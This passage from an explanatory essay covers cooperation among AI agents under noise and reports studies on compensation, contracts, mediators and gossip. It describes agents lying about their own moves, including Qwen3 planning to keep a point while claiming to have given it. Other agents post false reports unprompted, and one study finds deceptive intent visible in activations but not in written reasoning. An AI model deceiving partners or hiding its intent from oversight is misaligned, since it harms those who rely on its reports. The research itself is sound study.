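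These experiments included false promises and false claims of accident, but every agent saw its partner's actual move, even when that move was unintended.

### Paying for a mistake

Requiring compensation makes an apology harder to fake. Suppose an agent that defects must give its partner 3 points to be forgiven, which covers the partner's whole loss. A deliberate cheat keeps 5 − 3 = 2 points, less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. Any transfer above 2 points makes cheating unprofitable. After a real accident, an honest agent will give up the points if refusing would end cooperation for good and δ is at least 0.6. The pair loses 1 point per accident, half as much as under contrite tit-for-tat.

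A misreading undermines this arrangement because the accused agent knows that it cooperated and, as with private signals in general, the two agents have no shared record to settle the matter. If the accused hands over the points anyway to avoid conflict, its partner can collect 3 points for every false accusation. The accused could destroy the points instead, which would remove the partner's incentive to accuse it falsely, but the pair would then lose all 3 points at every misreading.

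In a second experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues let models offer compensation when they apologised. Scores were penalties, so an agent that had defected against a cooperator might have a penalty of 0 and its partner 10. The apologising agent could take over part of its partner's penalty. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did this after defecting against a cooperating copy of itself, both copies went on to cooperate. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3, apologies with compensation did not lead to mutual cooperation.

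Free apologies poorly predicted what some models did next. Mistral apologised after its partner had exploited it, then defected even when the partner cooperated. Claude apologised even after both had cooperated, and a partner can learn very little from an apology that an agent offers regardless of what happened.

The theory requires compensation to leave the giver worse off, but this transfer changed only the displayed penalties, and no model had to keep playing with a worse score. Both sides also saw the earlier outcome correctly, so neither could misread a move or demand compensation for something that hadn't happened.

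Lowering the sender's payoff doesn't by itself make a signal reliable either. Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated 1,800 agents playing single rounds at the standard payoffs. Each could send one of 100 signals, losing up to half a point by doing so, and decided whether to cooperate based on its partner's signal. Some cooperation survived, but defection remained more common, and the most frequent outcome was one player cooperating while the other defected. Whenever a signal began to win cooperation, exploiters adopted it too. That fits the calculation above, since half a point is far less than the 2 points gained by cheating, and honest and dishonest senders lost the same amount by sending the signal.

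### Records of what an agent intended

The two trading agents could settle some disputes with records. If a log shows that one agent ordered sound goods before the warehouse robot loaded junk, its partner can treat the delivery as an accident, or implementation error. If a camera recorded sound goods leaving the warehouse, the partner should check its own inspection software for a perception error. Neither record helps if the sending agent can edit it afterwards, or can order sound goods and arrange the "accident" itself.

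An AI agent's written reasoning may not show whether it broke a promise on purpose. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested whether classifiers could tell their deceptive agents' planned lies from sincere promises that noise had reversed. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation, a classifier given the agents' private reasoning scored 0.50, and one given their messages scored 0.65. A classifier using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, scored 1.00.

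So the difference between accident and intent was present inside the model, though its written reasoning did not reveal it. The result comes from one small model and only 25 accidents. The researchers also did not test models trained to hide their intentions from such a classifier. To use this method, a trading partner would need access to the other side's model, or an inspector whom both sides trust.

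### Contracts and mediators

Outside parties can do more than keep records. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of supporting cooperation among six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash:

- **Repetition.** The same two or three agents met again, with an 80% chance of another round, and saw the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Agents changed partners each round and saw the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
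- **Mediation.** Agents could let a mediator move for them. A typical mediator cooperates if everyone delegates and defects if anyone does not.
- **Contracts.** Agents could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The models themselves wrote and voted on the mediators' rules and the contracts. They played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games, involving trust, price-cutting and a common fund. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, where 0% is the result when everyone defects and 100% is the result when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers used replicator dynamics, in which better-scoring models spread. They could not do this for reputation.

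| | Prisoner's dilemma | All four games | All four, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36% | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 83% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 80% | 100% |

Contracts have an advantage under noise that this experiment didn't measure. They can make cheating unprofitable within a single round, so players don't have to retaliate in the next, and a mistake can't set off a cycle of retaliation. Suppose an outside judge misreads each move 10% of the time, and any player it finds to have defected pays the other 2.5 points. At the standard payoffs, a cheater gains at most 2 points but raises the chance of paying from 10% to 90%, and so loses 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 points on average. Honest players sometimes pay because of a misreading, but they receive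 as often as they pay, so each still averages 3 points. Players who had equally poor public evidence and had to punish each other by defecting could average at most 2.75.

The judge's evidence must not come from the players, because each would gain 2.5 points by accusing the other. Someone also has to enforce the payment. A mediator that makes the moves itself doesn't have to read them, but the agents must then give it control. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even after the group had chosen a mediator.

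Reputation helped least, and it helped slightly less when the models knew more about a partner's past. In theory, a fuller record should help more, because it shows whether a partner defected to exploit someone or to punish a defector. The models used even the simple record poorly. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record yet, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against one that had defected.

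Tewolde and colleagues gave the agents accurate histories throughout, so their experiment included no false reports or misperceived moves. Their proof that all four supports can sustain cooperation also assumes that players see moves exactly. The 99% for repetition, in particular, may fall when agents can misread moves, as plain tit-for-tat's full cooperation does.

### Gossip

Reputation depends on agents reporting what happened, and they can lie. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which nine agents took turns as donor and recipient, and no pair met twice. A donor could give up 1 point to give the recipient 5. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors could read the message before deciding whether to help the agent it described.

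The researchers told every agent to maximise its own long-term payoff. They calculated that gossip can sustain cooperation if δ is at least the cost of giving divided by the benefit, which is 1/5 here. They set δ to 0.99. Without gossip, selfish agents should never give. In another version, donors could also post true or false reports about themselves. The table shows how often donors gave.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip and self-reports |
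|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 71% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Gossip raised cooperation for every model, though the researchers ran each version only five times and some results varied widely between runs. When donors could lie about themselves, cooperation fell to 22% or less for three of the eight models, but Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation for most. Qwen3's reasoning was that it could keep its point and claim to have given it, because "future agents may weigh conflicting reports uncertainly", and a cheater that blames an accident relies on the same uncertainty.

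Messages also need an agreed meaning. When recipients could post only a 0 or a 1, with no convention about which meant approval, o4-mini's cooperation fell to 20%. Cooperation rose to 99% once the prompt explained that 1 meant approval.

Unlike the contract experiment, Zhu and colleagues' experiment included false reports by witnesses. They added two attackers that never gave, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared reports and stopped helping agents that had repeatedly refused to give. Some ordinary agents also posted false reports without being told to. For example, one agent running on Qwen3 condemned a donor for defecting when the donor had given.

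Every witness saw the donor's real move, so the study did not test misperception. A false report does the accused donor the same damage whether the witness lied or misread the move, but other agents may find a misreading harder to discount. The attackers in the study damaged their own reputations by refusing to give, whereas an honest witness with faulty inspection software has a good record, so others have good reason to believe its mistaken report.
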